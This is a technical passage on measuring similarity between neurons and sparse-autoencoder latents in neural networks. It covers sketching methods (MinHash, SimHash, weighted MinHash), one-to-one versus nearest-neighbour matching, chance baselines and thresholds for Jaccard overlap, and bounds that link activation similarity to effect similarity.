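That is only 9% more slots than 95% confidence requires. Two layers of 2,048 neurons each have twice as many pairs between them, about 4.2 million, which raises the requirement to 4,110 slots.

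Even this many slots do not guarantee that we find the same partners. Friedlander (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem*, studies the stability radius of an optimal matching, which is the largest error that every distance can have with the matching still certain to be optimal. To find it, we compare the optimal matching with every alternative, divide the difference in total distance by twice the number of neurons whose partners differ, and take the smallest result. In the example with A1 and A2, the totals differ by 0.05 and both neurons have different partners, so the radius is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. For neurons 4 and 6 in Kutomanov's experiment, a difference of 0.013 would give a radius of about 0.003, which is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.02 in the sketch distances for those pairs.

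The radius shrinks quickly as layers grow. If the distances are independent normal values with standard deviation $\sigma$, Friedlander shows that the average radius for $n$ neurons is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma}{2n\sqrt{2 \ln n}}$$

when $n$ is large. For 2,048 neurons this is about $\sigma/16{,}000$. The similarities of random neurons with 512 inputs have a standard deviation of 0.013, so the radius would be less than one millionth. Exact comparison on two million inputs has a sampling error of about 0.0004, some 500 times larger. In such a layer, a new sample would almost certainly change some partners even without any sketching. Each of these changes would barely affect the layer distance, but we shouldn't treat the list of partners as a discovery about the network.

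### One-to-one or nearest neighbor?

Trained latents can be much easier to match than random neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, using the cosine similarity between weight vectors.

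Each latent has two weight vectors, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, so they ran the algorithm once for each. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The Hungarian algorithm assigns every latent a partner, but most of the latents that weren't shared were not very similar to theirs.

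A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbor in the other autoencoder, even if other latents have the same match. In our example with four neurons, A1 and A2 would both match B1, and the mean distance would be 0.125 instead of 0.475. This rule gives a low distance even when one layer has many near-copies of a neuron and the other has only one, a difference that one-to-one matching would penalize.

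For Paulo and Belrose's latents, nearest-neighbor matching and the Hungarian algorithm mostly gave the same partners. They differed when the Hungarian algorithm paired a latent's nearest neighbor with another latent, leaving the first with a less similar partner. The proportion of shared latents was essentially the same under both rules. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used nearest neighbors for autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and checked the result against the Hungarian algorithm. The two sets of matched latents had a Jaccard similarity of 0.978.

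These studies compared weights, so they do not directly show how well activation sketches would do. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of latents that recur across seeds with those of their closest matches by weights. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best. With a gap that large, even a short sketch should rarely rank the second-best match first. Sketch errors would mainly change the partners of latents that have no good match, and those partners mean little anyway.

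It therefore helps to report both the layer distance and how many neurons have a close partner. In Kutomanov's exact matching, the two pairs with distances above 0.8 account for 28% of the total. Nearest neighbors are also more practical for very large autoencoders, since a cubic algorithm could take on the order of $10^{18}$ steps for a million latents.

### Shortlist, rescore and confirm

For two layers of 2,048 neurons, exact comparison takes about two minutes on one processor core, so we don't need sketches to match the neurons. With many more neurons or models, we can use sketches to shortlist candidates for each neuron, then compute exact similarities only for those candidates.

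A real counterpart only has to make the shortlist, which is much easier than ranking first. In the example with 2,048 candidates at $J = 0.3$ and a counterpart at $J = 0.4$, a 512-slot sketch ranks the counterpart first 90% of the time but puts it in the top 50 about 99.7% of the time. A 128-slot sketch puts it in the top 50 only about two thirds of the time, so we would need a longer shortlist or more slots. Checking 50 candidates per neuron takes about 102,000 exact comparisons, or 2.4% of all pairs between the two layers.

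We can let the errors determine the length of the shortlist instead of fixing it in advance. *BBC* (2026), a paper on searching large collections of vectors, gives each candidate's estimated distance an error range and computes the exact distance only when that range includes the cut-off.

*Bayesian Locality Sensitive Hashing for Fast Similarity Search* (Satuluri and Parthasarathy, 2011) describes BayesLSH-Lite, a method for finding all pairs above a chosen similarity that also saves time on comparing the sketches. It compares two sketches a few slots at a time and drops the pair as soon as it is very unlikely to reach the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and only 10 of the first 100 slots agree, there is little point in checking hundreds more. The method then computes exact similarities for the remaining pairs. In a typical case, the early checks removed 80% of the candidate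 pairs after eight bytes of each sketch and 99.98% after 32 bytes. Recall, the share of truly similar pairs that the method finds, was generally at least 97%.

To match neurons one to one, we can then run the Hungarian algorithm on the exact distances, with a distance of 1 for every pair outside the shortlists. If the algorithm pairs a neuron with one that was not on its shortlist, we should count the neuron as unmatched.

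Rescoring removes the sketch error but not the sampling error. For latents that are active on one token in 20,000, exact similarities from two million tokens are nearly as noisy as 128-slot sketches, so the best of many candidate pairs will again look more similar than it is. To correct this, we can measure the similarity of the chosen pairs on inputs that weren't used to choose them. If fresh inputs are scarce, we can split the sample by document, choose partners on each half, measure them on the other half, and average the two results. Berman and colleagues found that this kind of cross-fitting worked best in their simulations when the options were nearly equal, and that the uncorrected estimate was accurate enough when one option was clearly better. For choosing the best option rather than estimating its value, they recommend the uncorrected estimates from the full sample.

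*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) is a good example to follow for this last step. Li trained autoencoders for image models on 4,000 images and matched their latents by weights. A pair passed Li's main test if removing either latent changed the image model's output in nearly the same way. Li used 500 more images to predict which pairs would pass, another 500 to score them, and another 500 to score them again. As a control, Li shuffled the partners. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, compared with 640 of the 1,536 real ones.

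Li also shows why unusual pairs need to be retested on new images. Eight pairs stood out because a test that needs less computation consistently disagreed with the main test on both the scoring images and the fresh images. When Li scored these pairs again on another 250 new images, the disagreement persisted for only one.

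## How do activation rates and thresholds distort the overlap score?

Comparing full signatures removes the sketch's error, but the exact $J$ can still be misleading. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on 90% of inputs have a $J$ of about 0.82. If a larger autoencoder splits a latent into four equal parts, the latent and any one of those parts have a $J$ of at most 0.25. Both values also change with the threshold above which a neuron counts as active.

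### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose that neuron A is active on a share $p$ of inputs and neuron B on a share $q$, and that neither depends on the other. Both are active on a share $pq$, and at least one on $p + q - pq$, so the value of $J$ expected by chance is

$$J_0 = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

If two neurons activate independently at the same rate $r$, their expected Jaccard similarity is $r/(2-r)$. This is 1/3 for neurons active half the time, 0.036 for neurons active 7% of the time, and 0.000025 for latents active on one token in 20,000.

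When chance overlap is high, $J$ can rank an unrelated neuron above a related one. Suppose one neuron is active on half of all inputs. A second neuron, unrelated to the first, is active on 99% of inputs, and the two have a $J$ of 0.50. A third is active on 30% of inputs, and the first is also active on 80% of those, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Its $J$ with the first is only 0.43. Kutomanov excludes neurons that are active on every input, but that rule would keep the second neuron.

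We can test $J$ by keeping the two activation counts fixed and calculating how often random sets of those sizes would overlap at least as much. In the twelve-input example, neuron A has five active inputs, neuron B has four, and they share three. Of the 495 ways to place B's four active inputs, 75 share at least three with A, so the probability is 15% and a $J$ of 0.5 is weak evidence of a connection. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) applies this test to sets of ten attention heads, and *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) derives a chance level like $J_0$ for sets of model parameters. The choice of test matters because some give wrong p-values, as two recent methods for testing whether species occur together did in simulations by *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* of species whose occurrences were unrelated.

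All these calculations treat inputs as independent, but tokens from the same document are not. A better baseline for text would compare A's activity on each document with B's activity on a different document of the same length. This preserves each neuron's activation rate and runs of active tokens, but removes any real relationship between the two neurons' activity.

### Mamba and Pythia

One recent result is hard to interpret because it lacks a baseline. Nagaraj and colleagues searched Pythia, a transformer, for the best matches to latents from Mamba, which compresses all earlier text into a state of fixed size. These matches had scores from 0.234 to 0.411, and all but three were above 0.35. The researchers treat scores above 0.35 as strong alignment and conclude that the two architectures learn nearly the same concepts. However, they chose this cut-off after seeing the scores, and they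 acknowledge that no baseline exists for such a comparison.

The paper doesn't report the latents' activation rates, so we can't calculate the overlap score expected by chance. If each latent is active on one token in 1,000, the chance score is 0.0005, and a score of 0.35 is strong evidence of a shared concept. But if each is active on 52% to 58% of tokens, unrelated latents would score between 0.35 and 0.41, which is almost exactly the observed range.

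Latents are supposed to be much sparser than that, but the scores are suspiciously high and uniform. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia-70M, differing only in their random seeds. For 68% of the latents in one, the best match in the other had a $J$ below 0.1. Those autoencoders were trained on only about 200,000 tokens, which may have made them unusually unstable. Even so, it would be surprising if latents from a different architecture matched so much better. Nagaraj and colleagues counted every activation above zero, however weak, so high activation rates could plausibly explain the high scores.

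In that case, the three low scores may not reflect anything specific to Mamba, although the paper suggests they do. A latent that is active on 29% of tokens has an expected $J$ of 0.234 with an unrelated latent that is active on 55%. The conclusion that Mamba and Pythia broadly agree may still be right, since the paper cites another comparison of the two that used correlations and found the same. Activation rates and a baseline from mismatched documents would show whether the paper's own scores support it.

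*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* calculated a random baseline for autoencoders in which each latent's decoder direction uses only some of the 512 available coordinates. With seven coordinates, 85% of latents had no match with a $J$ of at least 0.1 in an ordinary autoencoder, compared with 97% for random sets of tokens of the same sizes. With 200 coordinates, the figures were 60% and nearly 100%. The latents therefore matched more often than chance, although the paper's main text puts the share of unmatched latents above the random baseline instead of below it.

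### Redundant latents

For latents that are rarely active, a high $J$ is much stronger evidence of similarity, but the right baseline may still be higher than $J_0$. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* counts about 1,700 latents as potentially redundant in an autoencoder for the image model CLIP, roughly half of those in its hierarchy, and about 700 in one for DINOv2, roughly a third. Each has a $J$ above 0.5 with its closest sibling, a latent with the same parent.

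Each autoencoder has 6,144 latents, of which 64 are active on each image, so the average activation rate is about 1% and $J_0$ is 0.005. The cut-off of 0.5 is nearly 100 times as high. But siblings are mostly active on inputs that also activate their parent, so they overlap more than two random latents would. If each is active on a third of the parent's inputs, independently of the other, their expected $J$ is 0.2. For an expected $J$ of 0.5, each would have to be active on two thirds of those inputs. Most of the pairs above 0.5 probably do have more in common than a parent, but they exceed the overlap expected from a shared parent by much less than they exceed $J_0$.

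### The cap on J

Chance can raise $J$, while unequal activation rates limit how high it can go. Two neurons can't share more inputs than the less active one has, and at least one of them is active on every input that activates the more active one. If A has $a$ active inputs and B has $b$, with $b \le a$, then

$$J \le \frac{b}{a}.$$

If a latent splits into four equally common parts, its $J$ with each part is therefore at most 0.25, even if every input that activates the part also activates the original. For the same reason, the count of redundant latents includes only siblings whose activation rates differ by less than a factor of two, so it would exclude a latent that duplicates a small part of another.

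Splitting happens in trained autoencoders. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the outputs of two text-embedding models. In an autoencoder with 512 latents, a single latent was active on 88% to 100% of the inputs in each of four groups, which began with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In one with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was still active on all the "ah" inputs, but on only 24% to 39% of each of the other groups. Three new latents were active on most of the inputs it had lost. If the four groups are equally common and we ignore all other inputs, $J$ between the old and new versions of the latent is at most 0.51, even though the embedding model had not changed.

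This kind of splitting isn't always permanent. For inputs that begin with "a", the match between the general category and its best latent got worse as the autoencoders grew, then improved in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders activate as many latents per input as the largest. A low $J$ between autoencoders of different sizes may therefore partly reflect how many latents each can activate per input.

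### Other measures of overlap

Other measures handle chance and unequal rates differently. We can compute all of them from the same table of counts, shown here for the twelve-input example:

| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A inactive | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Let $s$ be the shared count (3), $a$ and $b$ the two activation counts (5 and 4), and $N$ the number of inputs (12). The last column of the next table compares a latent that is active on 4% of inputs with one of its four equal parts:

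| Measure | Formula | Twelve-input example | Unrelated, both active half the time | Latent and a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | $s/(a+b-s)$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Dice | $2s/(a+b)$ | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Overlap coefficient | $s/\min(a,b)$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Phi coefficient | $\dfrac{Ns-ab}{\sqrt{ab(N-a)(N-b)}}$ | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Dice solves neither problem. It equals $2J/(1+J)$, so it ranks pairs in the same order as $J$. The F1 score that Peng and colleagues use to compare latents with known categories is the same measure as Dice. Unlike $1 - J$, $1 - \text{Dice}$ can violate the triangle inequality. For example, if one neuron is active only on input 1, another only on input 2, and a third on both, the first two are at distance 1 from each other, but each is only 1/3 from the third.

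The overlap coefficient removes the cap, since it is 1 whenever one neuron's active inputs all lie within the other's. It is the larger of two shares, which Balcells and colleagues call necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of a later latent's active inputs on which an earlier latent is also active, and sufficiency is the reverse. The researchers used necessity to look for latents that behave like a logical AND of two latents in the previous layer. One candidate was a latent for lamb. Two earlier latents, one for sheep and other animals and one for the word "Lamb", were active on at least 99.9% of the inputs that activated it. Comparing the two shares also shows which latent is more general. However, a neuron that is active on 99% of inputs has an overlap coefficient of about 0.99 with any unrelated, less active neuron, so this measure worsens the problem of chance overlap.

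The phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two signatures, corrects for chance overlap, so it is zero on average for unrelated neurons whatever their activation rates. But its maximum is still below 1 when the two rates differ. For rare neurons the maximum is about $\sqrt{b/a}$, where $a$ is the higher rate and $b$ the lower. A latent and another that fires on only a quarter of the first one's inputs therefore score about 0.5.

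*The Geometry of Concepts* compared these four measures and simple matching on about 16,000 latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Across 50,000 documents, it counted two latents as active together if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. It then grouped the latents by each measure and used two tests to check how well the groups agreed with the latents' decoder directions. Phi's groups agreed best on both tests, although every measure produced a group for code and mathematics.

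The long blocks may have given phi an advantage. An average of 41 latents were active on each token, so the average latent was active on about one token in 400. If tokens were independent, such a latent would be active in 47% of blocks, and two unrelated latents would have a $J$ of 0.31. The real rates were probably lower, because active tokens cluster and the study ignored activations of 1 or below. Correcting for chance still matters much more with blocks than with single tokens, where $J_0$ would be about 0.001. Agreement with decoder directions is also only one way to judge a similarity measure.

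We don't need a new sketch for any of these measures. A MinHash sketch gives an estimate of $J$, and if we have stored each neuron's activation count, we can solve the definition of $J$ for the shared count:

$$\hat s = \frac{\hat J (a+b)}{1+\hat J}.$$

With $N$, this fills in the whole table. In the twelve-input example, the ten-slot estimate of 0.6 gives 3.4 shared inputs instead of 3.

Converting $J$ to the overlap coefficient or phi can magnify the sketch's error. In the earlier example with neurons active on 20% and 2% of inputs, $J$ is only 0.089 because it cannot exceed 0.1, but the overlap coefficient is 0.9. A 512-slot sketch estimates $J$ with a standard error of 0.013. After conversion, the standard error is 0.12 for the overlap coefficient and 0.04 for phi, whose true value is 0.25. Li and König's improved estimator uses the same stored counts and reduces the error in the overlap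 coefficient to about 0.04.

### What counts as active?

So far we have taken the signatures as given, but they depend on a threshold. Suppose neurons A and B have these activation strengths on the six inputs that activate at least one of them:

| Input | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If any activation above zero counts as active, $J$ is 0.5. If an activation must reach 20% of the neuron's maximum, both neurons are active only on inputs 2, 6 and 8, so $J$ is 1. If it must reach half the maximum, A is active only on input 6 and B only on input 2, so $J$ is 0.

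Zero is the natural threshold for a ReLU neuron, and rescaling the neuron doesn't change which inputs exceed it. With a threshold of zero, however, a barely active neuron counts as much as a strongly active one. A higher threshold excludes weak activations, but a single value may not suit every neuron in a layer. Balcells and colleagues found that the maximum activations of latents in GPT-2 small vary widely, so one latent might never reach a fixed threshold that another nearly always exceeds. They therefore set each latent's threshold at 20% of its own maximum.

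A latent's maximum activation tends to grow with the sample size. Suppose its nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution, with many weak values and few strong ones. With a thousand active tokens, a little under a quarter would typically reach 20% of the maximum. With a million, only about 6% would. The same latent would appear four times rarer because we used more text, and a single extreme value could have the same effect.

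Another option is to pool all the activation values in a layer and use their median as the threshold. In a layer where more than half the values are zero, the median is also zero, so this is the same as counting every value above zero. With a smooth activation function such as SiLU, half of all values would exceed the threshold, but most of those values could come from neurons with large outputs.

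We can also set the share of inputs on which each neuron counts as active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) marks the strongest activations, such as the top 5%, and usually chooses the share for each similarity measure by testing it on a small set of neurons. If every neuron has the same share, unequal rates no longer cap the score, and every pair has the same chance level, 0.026 for a 5% share. But at 5%, a neuron that is active on 30% of inputs keeps only the strongest sixth of its activations, while a latent that is active on 1% doesn't have enough active inputs to fill its share.

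The share of neurons selected can greatly change the result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the sets of neurons that matter most for different tasks. With the top 0.05% of neurons, the average $J$ was 5.4 times as high for tasks from the same domain as for tasks from different domains, but with the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as high. The difference remained statistically significant at every cut-off. The paper suggests that less important neurons are shared more widely between tasks, and notes that larger sets would overlap more anyway. For random sets, going from 0.05% to 5% raises the expected $J$ about a hundredfold, from 0.00025 to 0.026.

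To compare a latent with a labeled category, researchers can use the data to choose the threshold. Peng and colleagues chose the latent and threshold with the highest F1 score on one set of labeled inputs, then measured the score on another set. The second set matters because choosing the best of many latents and thresholds inflates the score on the first. To match latents with each other, they used no activation threshold and instead required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.7 between activation strengths. In autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 60% of the latents for one embedding model and 66% for the other had a match in every larger autoencoder.

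Any single threshold can lose information carried by activation strength. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap between the ranges. They also found that changing a neuron's output only within one concept's range damaged other concepts less than switching the neuron off. If one concept activates a neuron weakly and another strongly, a signature with a threshold at zero has a 1 for both, while a threshold above the weaker activation turns it into a 0.

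### SimHash for cosine similarity

Sketches can preserve activation strength too. If we treat a neuron's activations on the $N$ sample inputs as a vector, we can compare two neurons by the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between their vectors:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two neurons' activations on input $i$. For the strengths in the table above, the cosine is 0.43. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change the cosine.

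SimHash estimates this angle. For each slot, we draw a random number from a normal distribution for every input and use the same numbers for all neurons. We multiply each of a neuron's activations by the input's random number, add up the products, and store 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it isn't. The stored bit records which side of a random hyperplane the neuron's vector lies on, the same idea HASTE uses to merge channels. Two neurons get different bits only if the hyperplane passes between their vectors, which happens with probability $\theta/\pi$. So if $\hat p$ is the share of slots that agree,

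$$\widehat{\cos\theta} = \cos\big(\pi(1-\hat p)\big).$$

For our two neurons, the angle is about 65 degrees, so 64% of slots should agree. We can build the sketch in a single pass by keeping one running sum per slot, and the finished sketch takes only one bit per slot.

SimHash is less suitable for pairs with little in common. With $K$ slots, the standard error of the estimated cosine is approximately

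$$\sin\theta\,\sqrt{\frac{\theta(\pi-\theta)}{K}}.$$

With 16,384 one-bit slots, which use the same memory as 512 MinHash slots of 32 bits, the standard error of the estimated cosine is 0.010 at a cosine of 0.5 and 0.012 at a cosine of zero. The error of MinHash shrinks as $J$ approaches zero, but this error doesn't shrink as the cosine approaches zero, so a cosine of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

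Cosine similarity doesn't remove the effects of activation rates either. Two unrelated ReLU neurons whose weighted sums are normally distributed around zero have an expected cosine of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. To correct this, we can subtract each neuron's mean activation, which turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation. In the sketch, just before storing a slot's bit, we subtract from its running sum the neuron's mean times the total of the slot's random numbers. If we use signatures instead of strengths, the result is an estimate of phi.

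Splitting a latent caps its cosine with each part. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if the parts never overlap and keep the latent's activation strengths, this cosine is the square root of the part's share of the latent's total squared activation. If four parts have equal shares, each has a cosine of 0.5 with the original latent. A part with 81% of the total has a cosine of 0.9.

### Weighted MinHash for graded overlap

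Weighted MinHash extends $J$ itself to activation strengths. The weighted Jaccard similarity is

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \max(x_i, y_i)}.$$

If all strengths are 0 or 1, $J_w$ equals the ordinary $J$. For our two neurons, the smaller values add up to 7 and the larger ones to 26, so $J_w$ is 7/26, or about 0.27.

When the strengths are whole numbers, ordinary MinHash is enough. We replace each input with as many separate items as its strength, so an input of strength 3 becomes three items. On input 6, neuron A then has items 1 to 10 and neuron B has items 1 and 2, so they share two of ten. The total number of shared items is the smaller of the two strengths summed over all inputs, and the total number in at least one set is the same sum with the larger strength. The ratio of these totals is $J_w$, so by the same argument as before, a slot agrees with probability $J_w$.

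For other strengths, we can draw a neuron's activations as a bar chart with one bar per input, throw random darts at the chart, and store the first dart that lands inside a bar. All neurons use the same darts in the same order. Two neurons store the same dart if the first dart to land inside a bar of either neuron lies inside both neurons' bars for that input, which again happens with probability $J_w$. So the share of matching slots is an unbiased estimate of $J_w$ with variance $J_w(1-J_w)/K$, and the triangle inequality still holds. Most darts would miss the bars of a rarely active latent, so in practice we would use consistent weighted sampling, which gives the same probabilities but goes through only the active inputs.

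Unlike the cosine, $J_w$ depends on scale. If two neurons have the same pattern of activation but one is always twice as strong, $J_w$ is 0.5. We therefore have to put the neurons on a common scale first, and the choice of scale affects the result. Without rescaling, a latent has a $J_w$ of 0.25 with one of its four equal parts. If we divide each neuron's activations by their total, $J_w$ falls to 0.14. For the two unrelated ReLU neurons, the chance level is 0.17, compared with 0.33 when we use bits.

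## Do neurons that activate on the same inputs do the same job?

Two neurons can be active on exactly the same inputs and have opposite effects. Suppose neurons A and B both have incoming weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5, but A has an outgoing weight of 3 and B has one of −3. Their signatures are identical on every sample, so $J$ is 1 and their sketches agree in every slot. But on the input (2, 0.5) both output 1.5, so A adds 4.5 to the next layer's sum and B subtracts 4.5. Removing only one of them would change the sum, while removing both would leave it the same.

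Kutomanov treats the overlap of two activation regions as a measure of functional similarity, reasoning that the region determines how a neuron responds to any input. This is nearly right for ReLU neurons. If two neurons in a layer activate on the same half-space, their weights and biases are proportional, so one neuron's output is a fixed multiple of the other's. But Kutomanov adds that this describes a neuron before it interacts with other neurons and layers, and A and B differ in those interactions.

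The difference matters for merging networks, one of the uses Kutomanov suggests. If A and B came from different networks and we averaged the weights of matched neurons, their outgoing weights would average to zero and the merged neuron would contribute nothing to the next layer.

### Three kinds of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish three ways in which two latents can be similar.

*Activation similarity*, $c$, compares when and how strongly the latents activate. It is the cosine that SimHash estimates, computed from their activations $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ over every input $x$. It ranges from 0 to 1 because activations are never negative.

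*Direction similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the latents' decoder directions, $d_A$ and $d_B$. It ranges from −1 to 1. For ordinary neurons, the vectors of outgoing weights take the place of the decoder directions.

*Effect similarity* compares how removing each latent changes the model's output. On every input, we subtract the latent's contribution, $h_A(x)d_A$, from the model's activations, run the remaining layers, and record how the output changes. The output might be the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token. The two latents' effect similarity is the cosine between their recorded changes over all inputs. It is −1 for neurons A and B.

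Effect similarity is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by "the same job", but it takes the most compute. If 50 latents are active on each token, measuring all their effects takes 50 extra runs of the later layers per token. Activation similarity needs only the activations, and it also works across networks, where directions usually can't be compared.

### Activation and direction can vary independently

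Suvorikova and colleagues use two small examples to prove that activation similarity and direction similarity don't constrain each other at all, even if the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations perfectly.

In one example, the model's activations always point in the same direction, with a strength $z$ that varies. Latent A is active when $z$ is at most 2, and latent B is active when $z$ is greater than 2. Both write in the same direction, so their direction similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

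In the other, the activations are always the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal strength. Latent A supplies one vector and latent B the other. The latents are always equally active, so their activation similarity is 1, but their direction similarity is 0 because the vectors are perpendicular.

The same result holds for bits, since $J$ is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. We can't determine what direction two latents write in from any value of $J$, however accurately we estimate it.

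### A limit on shared effects

Activation similarity constrains effect similarity under certain conditions. Suppose the output responds linearly, and in the same way on every input. Then adding a vector $v$ to the model's activations changes the output by $Gv$, for some fixed matrix $G$. Removing latent A on input $x$ changes the output by $-h_A(x)\,Gd_A$, and removing B changes it by $-h_B(x)\,Gd_B$.

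The dot product of these two changes is $h_A(x)h_B(x)$ times the dot product of $Gd_A$ and $Gd_B$. The second factor is the same on every input, so we can take it out of the average over inputs. Dividing by the overall sizes of the two latents' effects gives

$$\text{effect similarity} = c \cdot \cos(Gd_A, Gd_B).$$

A cosine is always between −1 and 1, so effect similarity must lie between $-c$ and $c$. For example, if two latents have an activation similarity of 0.3, their effect similarity can't exceed 0.3.

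Here are four cases from the proofs:

| Case | Direction similarity | Activation similarity | Effect similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, never active together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular directions that have perpendicular effects | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Perpendicular directions that have the same effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly parallel directions that have opposite effects | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

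The last case is the least intuitive. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the two latents' directions be $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, rescaled to length 1. The angle between them is only about 11 degrees. But if $u$ has no effect on the later layers, only the components along $v$ matter, and these are small, equal in size and opposite in sign.

Under the bound, low activation similarity is evidence against a shared effect, but an activation similarity of 1 is compatible with any effect similarity from −1 to 1. To show that two latents do the same job, we have to look at their effects.

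Low activation similarity is evidence against two neurons having the same effect on the same inputs, but they may still have the same effect on different inputs. In the first row of the table, both latents change the output in the same way, but on different inputs. The parts of a split latent are often like this. Whether they do the same job or several narrower ones depends on what we want to know.

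### Outputs that respond differently on different inputs

Real language models don't meet these conditions exactly, but Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error from nonlinearity. For instance, if the linear approximation of each latent's effect is off by at most 5% of the true effect's size, the resulting similarity between two latents' effects is off by at most 0.2.

The linear approximation's error depends on how the function behaves everywhere between the original activation and the one with the latent removed. For example, $F(z) = z + 10z^3$ has a slope of 1 and no curvature at $z = 0$, so the linear approximation there predicts that subtracting 1 from $z$ will lower the output by 1, but the output actually falls by 11.

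A bigger problem is that the output may respond strongly to a latent on some inputs and not at all on others. Suppose latents A and B are each active on 100 inputs, always with strength 1, and share ten of them. Their activation similarity is 0.1. If the output responds to the latents only on those ten inputs, and responds to both in the same way, their effect similarity is 1. Suvorikova and colleagues have a version of the bound for this situation, but it weights each input by how strongly the output responds to the two latents, and we can't get those weights from activations alone.

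Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, provide evidence on how often the response is constant. They removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in Gemma 2 2B's logits. If the linear response were constant, all the changes for one latent would point in the same direction and differ only in size. This was rare in all three types of autoencoder they tried.

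The changes were most scattered for latents that help the model follow instructions in the prompt, such as copying whichever word came after an earlier phrase, which makes sense because the word to copy is different each time. Latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these also usually spanned several directions.

In the same experiments, some latents overlapped heavily but mattered to very different degrees. In one task, the prompt assigns a label to each of several groups of trigger words, and the model has to give the right label when one of these groups appears among distracting words. Hoang and colleagues found nine latents that were active on at least 90% of the prompts. When they removed all nine, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed nine other latents with similar activation rates and strengths, accuracy averaged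 93.6%.

If the other latents were also active on at least 90% of the prompts, every pair with one latent from each group had a $J$ of at least 0.8 on those prompts. Unrelated latents this active overlap about as much by chance, so a $J$ of 0.8 is little evidence here that two latents are similar. But anyone who sampled only these prompts and treated 0.8 as a close match would have grouped all 18 latents together.

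*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) similarly shows that when a score ranks latents by how closely their activations are associated with a task, removing a higher-scoring latent doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. Its example compares the latents that one such score ranks first and 23rd out of 39. The reason it gives is that ordinary text only shows how the model responds to activations that occur naturally, and removing a latent may produce activations that don't.

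### From graded activations to J

The bound uses activation strengths, whereas $J$ uses bits. If each latent has a constant strength whenever it is active, we can convert one into the other. With $s$ shared inputs and activation counts $a$ and $b$, activation similarity becomes $s/\sqrt{ab}$. For a given $J$ this is smallest when $a = b$, and largest when one latent's active inputs all lie within the other's, which gives

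$$\frac{2J}{1+J} \le c \le \sqrt{J}.$$

In the twelve-input example, $J$ is 0.5 and $c$ is $3/\sqrt{20} = 0.67$, close to the lower limit. Under the linear conditions, effect similarity can't exceed $\sqrt{J}$. This constraint is fairly weak, because we need a $J$ below 0.01 to rule out an effect similarity above 0.1.

When strengths vary, that constraint no longer holds. Suppose two latents are each active on 100 inputs and share only one, so $J$ is 0.005. If both have a strength of 100 on the shared input and 1 on all the others, their activation similarity is 0.99. Conversely, two latents that are active on the same two inputs have a $J$ of 1, but if one has strengths of 100 and 1 and the other has 1 and 100, their activation similarity is 0.02. Their effect similarity would then be at most 0.02 under the linear conditions, even if they wrote in the same direction.

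Overlap in the inputs that activate two latents, A and B, limits how similar their effects can be, whatever the linearity or strength of those effects. Let $p_A$ be the share of A's total squared effect that comes from inputs on which B is also active, and define $p_B$ in the same way. Removing an inactive latent has no effect, so inputs on which only one latent is active add nothing to the similarity. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, effect similarity is therefore at most $\sqrt{p_A p_B}$ in absolute value.

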